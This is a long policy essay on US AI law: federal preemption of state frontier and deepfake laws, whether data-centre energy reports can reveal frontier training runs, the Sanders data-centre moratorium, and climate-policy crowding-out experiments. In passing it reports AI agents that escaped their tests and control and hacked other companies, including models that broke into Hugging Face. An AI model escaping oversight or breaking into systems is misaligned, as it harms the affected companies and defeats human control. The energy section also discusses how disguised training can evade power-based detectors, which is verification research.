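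The Great American AI Act, a House draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, treated building a model differently from using it. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, but not general laws or rules that apply at or after deployment (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that laws on companion chatbots would therefore survive, but the three state laws on frontier AI might not.

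Trahan's office also listed parts of a synthetic-media law among the state laws the federal bill would freeze. That law is SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers to mark generated content. The office also named parts of AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*; Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A deepfake law could stay exempt from the freeze if it applied to people who published deepfakes, but could lose that exemption if it told developers how to build their products.

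Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft on 16 June. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court against state laws it was meant to spare, Broadband Breakfast reports. Their fear is reasonable because a company can nearly always argue that a rule about a product's output affects how it must build the product.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, replaced that division with a list of subjects. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House text bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in frontier risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The first two subjects cover only matters related to catastrophic risk. California's rules on marking and training-data summaries would therefore probably survive, although the June draft would have overridden them at least in part.

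Section 9 also expressly preserves general laws, rules for businesses and individuals who use AI, protections for minors and rules on a state's own AI. Takedown duties and grid-connection charges aren't among the barred subjects anyway. If Utah had passed HB 286, it could probably have kept the child-protection plans for chatbots while losing the frontier safety plans.

A deepfake law might run into trouble over incident reporting. The definition covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a serious failure of a safeguard, and isn't clearly limited to catastrophic harm. Suppose a state required the developer of an image generator to report whenever its filters failed and users made fake nudes. The clause on minors would protect the rule for images of children. For images of adults, the developer could argue that Section 9(b) bars the rule, although the heading "Frontier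 AI Incident Reporting" would count against that reading.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. It might cover only duties that states add after the Act passes, which would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law in force. But Trahan's July summary lists those three laws as the clause's targets, and the text bars states from "enforcing" such duties as well as adopting them.

Section 9 has no expiry date; the three-year limit that Fiefia still criticised in December comes from the June draft. Section 9 is also not delayed until the federal duties begin. If the bill passed in July 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rule at once, while developers would have until July 2028 to publish a federal framework. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress in a statement carried by Capitol Releases to keep state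 laws in force until their replacements are ready.

### The floor proposed in November

Trahan's outline of 19 November would make Section 9(b) a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would remain in force. Her office had not released the full text by the end of November. The outline's effect would depend largely on who decides which law is more protective, and whether they compare whole laws or single provisions.

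California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and the July bill gives them 72 hours, so the bill would override California's deadline. Penalties are harder to compare. New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the bill allows $1 million for each day a violation lasts. New York's maximum is higher for a violation that lasts two days and lower for one that lasts four.

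A federal floor would give companies a common minimum but let states such as New York or Illinois keep adding to it, so companies that want a single rulebook would get less from it than from a law overriding state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

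### Why narrow laws were spared

Narrow laws may have survived these proposals because they do not regulate AI developers. The June draft best supports this explanation, since it spared rules on use but overrode a marking rule that applied to the companies making the generators. The Colorado dispute also fits, though the administration objected to the act's approach to discrimination as well.

Other reasons seem to matter at least as much. Few members of Congress want to vote against child protection, and states have long made decisions about land and local electricity. Neither reason depends on whether a law binds developers. Even some duties on developers would remain in force under the July bill, because the subjects it bars are mostly those the federal act would regulate itself.

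Under the July clause, a state that starts small could keep its deepfake and data-centre laws, train its officials and win its court cases, but federal law could then stop it from adding duties on catastrophic risk. The November floor would let the state use what it had learned to pass a frontier law stricter than the federal one.

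## Whether energy reports show what frontier developers are training

The federal proposals would leave most rules on data centres in place, and some of those rules produce regular reports on electricity use. It is reasonable to hope that these reports could reveal an undeclared training run, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity.

A chip uses a little energy for every operation, and the data centre uses additional energy to remove the heat. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calculates that if everyone on Earth did one operation a second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years. That is roughly 10^26 operations (FLOP), the threshold in the American frontier laws.

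### From compute to electricity

A training run's energy use is roughly its training compute divided by the useful operations each chip does per second, multiplied by the power each chip draws. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, a chip from 2022, implies a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second for numbers stored in 16 bits. Chips in a large run often wait for data or for each other. At an assumed 40% of the peak, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

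The chip itself draws up to 700 watts. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the run needs about 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A 50-megawatt (MW) site could power about 36,000 of these chips and finish the run in about 82 days.

These assumptions are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with the chip. It also depends on the number format, because chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data-centre tracker, lists 8-bit as the usual format for frontier training. The table keeps the 40% assumption and adds two newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the GB300's power at 2.12 kilowatts with cooling. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 of its current Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kilowatts each.

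| Chip and number format | Million chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Energy (GWh) | Days at a 50 MW site | Complete runs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 | 98 | 82 | 4 |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 | 49 | 41 | 8 |
| GB300, 16-bit | 28 | 59 | 49 | 7 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 14 | 29 | 25 | 14 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 17 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 4 | 10 | 8 | 44 |

The last row is probably optimistic, since a faster chip is harder to keep busy.

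A 50 MW site running at full power all year would use 438 GWh. An operator that reported this total could have completed four training runs on H100s, 44 on Rubins, or none if it used the chips all year to answer customers' questions.

A low total is more informative because it can rule out a run of this size. On these assumptions, a site at the European Union's reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts could not complete the run in a year, because it would use only about 5 GWh with cooling, half the smallest figure in the table. But NVIDIA lists a 4-bit training format for Rubin that would reduce the energy for the run to about 5 GWh, roughly what the site would use in a year.

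Figures on water and emissions add very little information about what a developer is training. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh to train its Grok 4 model in Memphis, then multiplies that by standard rates to get 754 million litres of water and 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide. At a real site, both would depend on how the operator cools and powers the chips, whatever the chips are computing.

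### What an annual total leaves out

To interpret the 438 GWh, an official would first need to know the number and type of AI chips at the site. These determine the maximum compute available, which the table suggests could vary about tenfold between sites with the same electricity use. The EU's form asks for server capacity but not the number of AI chips.

The official would also need to know who uses the chips. A building full of chips rented to a frontier developer might be one of five used together for a large training run, but the same building would be of little interest if a bank and a film studio rented it.

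Data on load over time would help too. A training run tends to draw high power for weeks, whereas demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls through the day. But operators can fill the quiet hours with other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw heavy power, and concludes that power data can't separate AI training from such work without other signals.

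Energy reports still don't separate training from inference. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a site that companies may use to experiment on, train and deploy models, so one meter may cover all three. In a 2025 report, Epoch AI estimated that the AI industry's power demand was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. By July 2026, it was reporting that companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. An industry average can't show how a single data centre used its power.

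### What outsiders can already see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and distinguishes them from warehouses by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Backup diesel generators usually need a local air-quality permit, which may list their number and capacity. One regional grid operator, MISO, has also published announcements of large new electricity loads.

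Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power largely from its cooling fans. Its model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, uses a unit's type and the number and size of its fans to estimate how much heat the unit can remove. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

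Power is harder to estimate at some sites. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them.

Epoch AI says that about 80% of its estimates of computing equipment's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it puts a site at 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. Its estimates of cooling capacity could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, though it has not seen errors that large in practice. It estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database is most likely to miss sites below 100 MW, such as the 50 MW site in the example.

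The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a research company, sells a similar model privately. Its customers may therefore know more about a data centre than the officials responsible for it.

A mandatory energy report would improve on this mainly by covering unnoticed sites and by showing how much power each site used as well as its capacity. But for large sites, power is already better known than which chips are installed or who uses them. Epoch AI often has to infer the chips from what their likely owner has bought. It also says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because rental deals are often secret. Current energy reports don't identify the users either.

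### Reading the meter more closely

Researchers have started to test whether better measurements could reveal what chips are doing. The approach comes mostly from work on international agreements, where an inspector can't simply take the operator's word.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers recorded the power drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models their software had not seen before. But they measured power at the chip ten million times a second, which no utility meter does.

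In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect training from a whole facility's power use. When thousands of chips train one model together, they pause their calculations about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Chips answering customers' requests don't produce this rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. The researchers built a detector that follows the rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down.

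In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. When each reading averaged a full second, it caught only 32%. A meter that takes two readings a second produces about 63 million a year, while an annual energy report contains one total.

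A 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that trained nothing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined results over 24 hours, which cut false alarms to about 0.1% per day. Operators who disguised their training sometimes escaped this combined test, but the most effective disguise worked in only 13% of runs and made learning far less efficient.

The main weakness is that all the facility data were simulated, because companies don't share their real measurements. The detector also finds rhythms rather than training itself, so it might be set off by large batches of routine inference or by the fine-tuning that many ordinary companies do. A regulator could use an alarm as a reason to ask questions, but not yet as proof.

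Inspectors may know that training took place without knowing how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone only weakly limit the amount of hidden computing, but that the limit becomes much tighter if, among other conditions, inspectors can re-run and check the declared work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, a way to use such checks. The operator shows what its chips did, and inspectors subtract the verified work from the site's total capacity. The 50 MW site with H100s has about 313 million chip-hours a year, and an 8-bit training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 35 million. The operator would therefore have to account for about 278 million chip-hours, or 89%, to rule out a hidden run of that size.

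Even an honest declaration of training compute may not match the number of operations the chips performed, because developers often repeat some calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP might involve 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

### Runs that energy data would miss

A developer can split a training run across several data centres. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model this way. If the data centres have different owners, their energy reports might never reach the same official. Someone would have to add up the developer's energy use across all its landlords, some of them abroad, to see the whole run.

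Splitting a run across sites has drawbacks, because distant chips need fast links to exchange results. The American Public Power Association, reporting on research by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, says that training has historically needed a large, localised power supply. According to Latitude Media, the same research estimated that a large training run drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and projected that one would draw more than 4 GW by 2030. Even if a developer divided a 4 GW run among ten sites, each would still draw 400 MW and be easy to find. Energy data are therefore better for locating the very largest runs than for enforcing a fixed threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, because each generation of chips needs less electricity to reach it.

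Developers can also make a model more capable after its initial training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to favour the successful attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, so a meter that could detect training might still classify much of this work as answering users' requests. A developer may also give a finished model better tools or more time to work on each question, without a new training run. The extra electricity, if any, would not show whether the model had become better at breaking into computers.

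### Changes that would make the reports useful

The best addition to existing rules would be a requirement that operators report the number and model of AI chips at each site every few months. Officials could then calculate the most compute each site could have supplied. Operators would lose some secrecy about their expansion plans, but not much at large sites, where outsiders already make reasonable estimates.

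Operators should also name any tenant that uses more than a set amount of power and state its share of the total. Without names, officials can't add up one developer's power use across sites or identify a company that has enough compute for a frontier model but has never registered. Naming tenants would reveal more confidential information, however. Rivals could use the list to guess when a developer was preparing a large training run, and thieves could work out which buildings might hold valuable model weights. Officials should therefore receive the names but not publish them.

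The European Commission already holds confidential energy figures for individual data centres in the EU, and its AI Office can ask developers for their training compute and energy use. If developers also had to say where they trained each model, and the AI Office could use the data centre figures, it could compare the two. If a developer claimed to have used 30 GWh at a site that reported only 20 GWh, the AI Office could ask it to explain the difference. This check would work only for data centres in the EU, and many of the largest are in the United States.

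Under the proposed US reporting bill, operators would probably claim the exemption for confidential commercial information to keep details of their chips and tenants out of the public reports. Congress could instead require a separate confidential filing and send it to the official who oversees frontier developers, since the Environmental Protection Agency would have no obvious use for it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology convene a consortium on measurement standards. The consortium could define how to count chips and how to divide their hours between training, experiments and inference.

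Regulators should hold off on continuous power readings until researchers have tested them at a working data centre. These readings would reveal the most about training, including when a run started, stalled and finished, and sensors closer to the chips might expose trade secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which observers recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A regulator can learn more about a particular model, with less risk to trade secrets, by asking its developer for the training compute and checking the answer against chip and tenant records.

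## Whether a data-centre moratorium would lead to AI safety law

Even detailed energy reports don't restrict what a frontier developer can train. A halt on building data centres would cost developers money every month, and one bill in Congress would use that cost as pressure to pass a safety law. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The Act would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, AI's effects on workers and the data centres themselves.

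### The halt and the conditions for lifting it

The bill's findings are mostly about AI itself. They cite ten technology leaders, executives and researchers, six of them on the loss of jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance that AI will wipe people out at 10 to 20%. A second list covers calls for regulation or a pause, including a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Electricity comes up once, in an item about a Meta site in Louisiana that will use three times as much as New Orleans.

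A site qualifies as an AI data centre if someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 MW and has either liquid cooling or the capacity to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Adjoining sites under common ownership count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the 20 MW threshold by dividing a campus into 15 MW buildings.

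Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that ordinary cloud and business data centres can also meet the equipment test. She estimates that AI accounted for about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025. The test is easy to apply because an inspector can see cooling pipes without learning what the chips compute, but it would also stop sites that have nothing to do with AI risk.

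Existing data centres could keep running, but companies couldn't upgrade them, and half-finished projects would have to stop. The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensure everything in the table and expressly end it.

| Subject | What the laws must ensure |
|---|---|
| Safety | The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release |
| Workers | Policies prevent job losses from AI, and the public shares in AI companies' wealth |
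| Bills and environment | New data centres don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment |
| Local consent | Affected communities can approve or reject a data centre |
| Subsidies and labour | New data centres get no government subsidy and create union jobs |

The safety condition requires products to be "safe and effective", the same words that American drug regulators use. It has no compute threshold, so read literally it would require federal approval for a spelling checker as well as a frontier model. It also applies only from release. OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face, so Congress could meet the condition in full with a law that did not cover tests before release.

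The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre and could subpoena records and carry out inspections. The reports would have to cover topics including water, noise and wages. They would not have to cover the chips installed or the companies using them, which a frontier regulator would most want to know about.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work outside them, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would start immediately, before the United States had such laws itself. Probably no country has all of them yet.

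### Why a costly default might work

When Congress does nothing, frontier developers carry on as before, so opponents of a safety bill only have to delay it. Under the moratorium, construction would stay halted until Congress acted. Suppose a company loses $500 million a month while its unfinished data centres stand idle, and expects a safety law to cost it $3 billion. If it thinks the halt would otherwise last longer than six months, it should prefer the law.

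The company could also lobby for repeal. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later one could end the halt even if none of its conditions had been met. But repeal would have to survive a Senate filibuster and a possible veto. That would make the halt easier to keep than to pass, which gives the threat some force.

Some companies might not want the moratorium lifted, because a developer that already has plenty of data centres could benefit from a rule that stops its rivals from building any. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues from the left that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth its supporters want to stop. A shortage of data centres is one way that could happen. The bill tries to address this with its condition on sharing wealth, but that would help only once Congress had agreed to it.

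The length of the list may also weaken the pressure for safety. A company willing to accept federal testing might still fight the bill to avoid sharing its wealth. In a compromise, Congress would be most likely to keep whatever costs the industry least. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) notes that some companies have already pledged to cover their costs so that other customers don't pay them. A deal on electricity bills would therefore be easy to offer, and the moratorium could end with households protected but no safety review.

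A Congress that could pass a data-centre moratorium over a filibuster and a veto could presumably pass a safety law directly. Supporters of the moratorium can answer that the two measures would attract different votes. A member whose constituents are furious about electricity prices might vote to stop construction without caring how companies test their models.

### What supporters want from it

Sanders argues that AI is changing faster than democratic government can respond. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), he objects to a handful of billionaires making decisions that will reshape the economy and the future of humanity, and he wants a pause so that the public can debate them first. Ocasio-Cortez cites more immediate harms, including government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. She blames all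 of them on the lack of federal AI law, so for her the pause responds to both narrow and existential harms.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is more concerned with where companies build. Its main example is a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected people who breathe the same air. The institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a temporary national halt, during which states, towns and utility commissions would write their own rules. Congress would promise not to override stricter ones.

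AI Now praises Sanders's bill as a strong example, but its own proposal would work differently. Companies can wait out a halt with a fixed end, which removes most of the bargaining pressure. AI Now also wants the halt to allow time for rules on data centres, so its version could fully succeed without producing a law on frontier models.

Some people whose main fear is an AI catastrophe would support a data-centre moratorium, even though they think it is poor policy, because opponents of data centres are numerous and already organised. Few voters, by contrast, have heard of frontier regulation. AI safety campaigners could offer to help these opponents in exchange for adding a clause on untested AI models to a county ban or ballot measure. Even if a court later struck down the clause, voters would have started to ask what an untested model is.

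A reader who replied to Purser's essay in Asterisk made a milder version of this case, comparing Sanders's bill with the campaign for more housing, which unites property developers, free-market enthusiasts and socialists despite their dislike of one another. The reader suggested that a bill that takes worries about jobs and the environment seriously might get people with those worries to listen to arguments about AI risk. This is plausible, though polls suggest that most opponents of data centres object to the buildings themselves.

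### State and local halts

A company that can't build in one place can usually build in another. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* calls a state's control over the technology "largely an illusion" for this reason. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, also doubts that a few state bans would affect progress in AI, provided the movement stays in states like New York and projects can go to places like Texas. By August 2026 the governors of both states had ordered pauses, so the relocation argument was a little weaker than in spring.

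Andy Masley, a blogger who defends data centres against environmental criticism but worries about advanced AI, thinks state and local halts miss the sites where companies train frontier models. He estimates that there are perhaps a dozen of these campuses, often far from neighbours who would object, and he knows of no local block that has affected one. The refused projects would mostly have served customers. He adds that any pressure to spread computing across smaller buildings would make it somewhat harder to know where frontier training is happening.

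Masley also passes on an estimate from Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, that a state that banned new data centres for a year would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. Masley finds this assumption unrealistic, and if he is right, the delay would be shorter.

Masley doesn't give the calculation behind the figure. Five to ten hours is 0.06 to 0.11% of a year, so the ban would slow progress by roughly a thousandth while it lasted. That is easy to believe for a state with few projects, but harder for Texas, even if companies never build most of the hundreds of gigawatts they have asked to connect there. If bans in all fifty states each had the same effect, the total delay would be 10 to 21 days. A national halt would probably cause a longer delay, because the shortage of chips in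 working data centres would get worse the longer the halt lasted.

State and local halts also put no pressure on developers to make AI safer. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centres above 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. New York's governor told the state's environmental agency to use its one-year pause on permits to look for ways to address concerns about how data centres operate. A frontier developer couldn't have satisfied either government by making its models safer, so these measures gave it no reason to accept a safety law.

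### A national halt

A federal moratorium would stop companies from moving projects to another state, but some projects might go abroad. Purser notes in Asterisk that Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 while companies kept building elsewhere in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She also cites a projection that data-centre capacity in the Middle East will rise from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years.

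Those figures seem small beside American demand. ERCOT expected its pause to affect 17 Texas projects by the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand is 6.6 GW, twice the Middle East's projected total. Other countries could take some of the displaced work, but they would need years to take most of it.

Sanders's export ban is also meant to block this route. Purser objects that it would make foreign governments adopt American priorities on unions and subsidies before they could buy chips. She also warns that long export controls encourage countries such as China to make their own chips. Congress could meet the first objection by tying exports to safety rules alone. Despite his criticism, Masley thinks a national halt with strict export controls might be good AI governance, so he and Sanders mainly disagree about whether the movement will ever achieve one.

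During the halt, developers could keep training on the chips they already have and spend their construction money on research and power supplies, then build new sites quickly once it ended. How long existing sites would remain competitive depends on whether replacing chips counts as "upgrading", another term the bill doesn't define. Replacing H100 chips with Rubins could let a site do up to about five times as much training on the same power. The bill's definition of a data centre includes its server racks, so replacing the racks would probably count as an upgrade. Under that reading, developers would have to rely on ageing hardware, and the halt would slow them much more.

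Masley expects a moratorium to hurt customers first, because companies short of computing power can ration access or raise prices while they continue training. The public would then know less about what the best models can do, just as those models became more dangerous. This would be bad for safety, but a national halt would also make rationing expensive for developers. Every chip moved from customers to training would bring in no revenue in the meantime, and a developer that depends on sales couldn't do this for long.

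Critics disagree about how much a national halt would slow AI. Some who share Sanders's fear of extinction guess that a year-long halt would delay frontier models by a matter of months. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, write that pausing data centres amounts to pausing AI, but they too say it would give no extra time for safety. If pausing data centres does pause AI, whether that gives more time for safety depends on what governments do during the pause.

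The bill does little to make that time useful, since it provides no money for safety research and creates no agency to prepare the review of AI products. Brookings argues that local and state pauses work only if officials use them to collect data and negotiate, which is surely true of a national pause too. Purser would rather have Congress fund a stronger federal testing institute, make evaluations of frontier models compulsory and protect whistleblowers. Congress could do all three with or without a halt.

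### Party politics

Purser fears that a halt led by progressives would mark AI safety as a left-wing cause when it needs votes from both parties. All nine cosponsors of the House version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), H.R. 9442, are Democrats. But neither party is united on the subject. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* quotes two Democratic senators against the bill. Mark Warner called it "idiocy", and John Fetterman said such a moratorium would put China first. According to Brookings, Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has supported a moratorium in her state. The governor who paused connections in Texas is also a Republican. Purser acknowledges that the bill might even prompt some Republicans to think harder about AI governance.

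Weak environmental claims may harm the safety movement's reputation more than Sanders does. Masley points out that AI safety campaigners already ask the public to believe surprising things about the future. If they repeat misleading statistics about data centres and water to win allies, people who check those statistics may dismiss their warnings about AI too. Sanders's findings avoid this problem because they never mention water. However, Purser noticed that Sanders began one statement with the environment and electricity costs and ended with AI safety.

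### The bill's prospects and its successors

On the day Sanders introduced the bill, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. At the end of August, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no action on the Senate text since its referral to committee. Both versions lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They have gained a useful ally in Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who has called for a national moratorium and will probably chair the committee once his party takes control. President Trump would still almost certainly veto a moratorium.

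In November the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which campaigns against continual economic growth, proposed a Limits to AI Act. Kirsten Stade's *Beyond a moratorium* (Resilience, 2026) introduces it as a way to limit AI's threats to humanity and nature. The article begins with the AI agents that escaped their tests and the risk of extinction, then turns to energy, water and pollution. Stade writes that the largest data centre of 2010 could draw 0.1 GW and that Nvidia has announced one a hundred times larger. Like Sanders's bill, the proposal combines AI safety with environmental protection. Legislators could easily separate the two, and limits on energy and water would be easier to pass.

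Sanders himself has turned to legislation aimed at AI developers. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. When the two unveiled the bill later that month, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

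The new bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal department had written rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would set prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator might have to decide quite soon whether a model already on sale meets that definition.

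Sanders's two bills came less than six months apart, but the first, a data-centre moratorium, doesn't seem to have made the second possible. Congress had not passed the moratorium, so it had not delayed any company's construction. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office attributes the new bill to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped control and hacked other companies. Like the moratorium, the new bill would make a costly pause the default, since developers would have to wait until the regulator was ready, but the pause would apply to their models instead of their data centres.

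## Whether narrow laws build or use up support for frontier laws

Bernie Sanders followed his bill against data centres with one against superintelligence, but other politicians may stop after the easier bill. Masley argues that public attention is scarce. A politician who passes or merely campaigns for a data-centre moratorium gets credit for "doing something about AI". Anyone who then proposes rules for frontier models is asking for a second AI law, which voters may think unnecessary.

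He also imagines an election in which one candidate wants heavy regulation of frontier developers and the other wants to ban data centres. He suspects voters would see the ban as the tougher position, although he thinks state bans barely slow the companies down. He admits that he doesn't know, and that the public may get both kinds of law. He is writing about moratoria, but the same reasoning applies to deepfake laws, which far more legislatures have passed.

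Narrow laws might use up support for frontier laws in two ways, which need different evidence. Voters might hear about a new law, conclude that the government has AI under control and stop supporting further laws. Or they might stop paying attention to the subject, so that they would still favour a frontier law if asked but never demand one. A poll could detect the loss of support. The loss of attention is harder to detect, because the poll's question draws voters' attention back to the subject.

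### Easy and hard climate policies

Nobody appears to have tested either claim with a real AI law. The closest experiments come from climate policy, where a government can often choose between a cheap, popular measure and a carbon tax.

In 2019 a team of American behavioural scientists published six experiments with about 4,400 people. The first involved a cheap policy and a costly one. The cheap policy was a green-energy default, under which electricity companies enrol households in a renewable plan unless they opt out. The costly policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Half the respondents could only accept or reject the tax. The other half could choose the tax, the default, both or neither, so nobody had to give up one policy to get the other. Support for the tax was 70% among those offered only the tax and 55% among those also offered the default.

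The table gives the share of people who supported the costly policy. The p-value is the probability of a gap in support at least as large as the one observed if the cheap measure had no effect.

| Respondents and policies | Costly policy alone or first | Cheap measure also available or first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people; carbon tax, green default | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| 800 people; same policies, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
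| Same 800; tax described as painful | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
| 802 people; painful tax, green default | 45% | 26% | under 0.001 |
| Same 802; painful tax, retirement-savings default | 44% | 44% | 0.910 |
| 1,208 people; carbon tax, green default | 61% | 43% | under 0.001 |
| Same 1,208; larger social security tax, savings default | 59% | 41% | under 0.001 |
| 641 policy-school alumni; carbon tax, green default | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |

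The retirement default left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They backed away from the tax only when the easy measure dealt with the same problem. More than half of the alumni had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, yet their support fell by about as much as other people's.

The order of the decisions mattered in only one direction. People who considered the tax first were just as willing to accept the green default afterwards, and about 86% did so. A legislator who applied this result literally would hold the vote on the frontier bill before the vote on deepfakes, rather than starting with narrow laws.

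The researchers also found two ways to remove the effect. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first. When they considered the default first, support was 60%, but it rose to 72% if they learned that the default would cut emissions only slightly, and to 73% if they learned that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes. Neither message made the default less popular. If that carries over to AI, the sponsors of a deepfake law could say that it does nothing about the most capable models without losing support for it.

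A larger experiment tested whether people's own efforts have a similar effect. Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan, where the government had asked households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Half of them first ticked off the energy-saving actions they took at home. This half was about 13% less likely than the rest to support a higher carbon tax, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). Werfel's paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), reports a larger effect among people who had done more, and suggests that the checklist made energy and the environment seem less pressing.

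A checklist with a single very easy action had no effect. One modest deepfake law might therefore satisfy hardly anyone, while a long list of AI laws might satisfy many. But the results are inconsistent, because just ticking a box to agree that recycling was important reduced support by 15%.

### Later results

Other researchers have found the effect in some settings but not others. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home became less supportive of climate policy for farming. Their support for biodiversity policy changed less, which again suggests that people substitute one measure for another mainly when both address the same problem.

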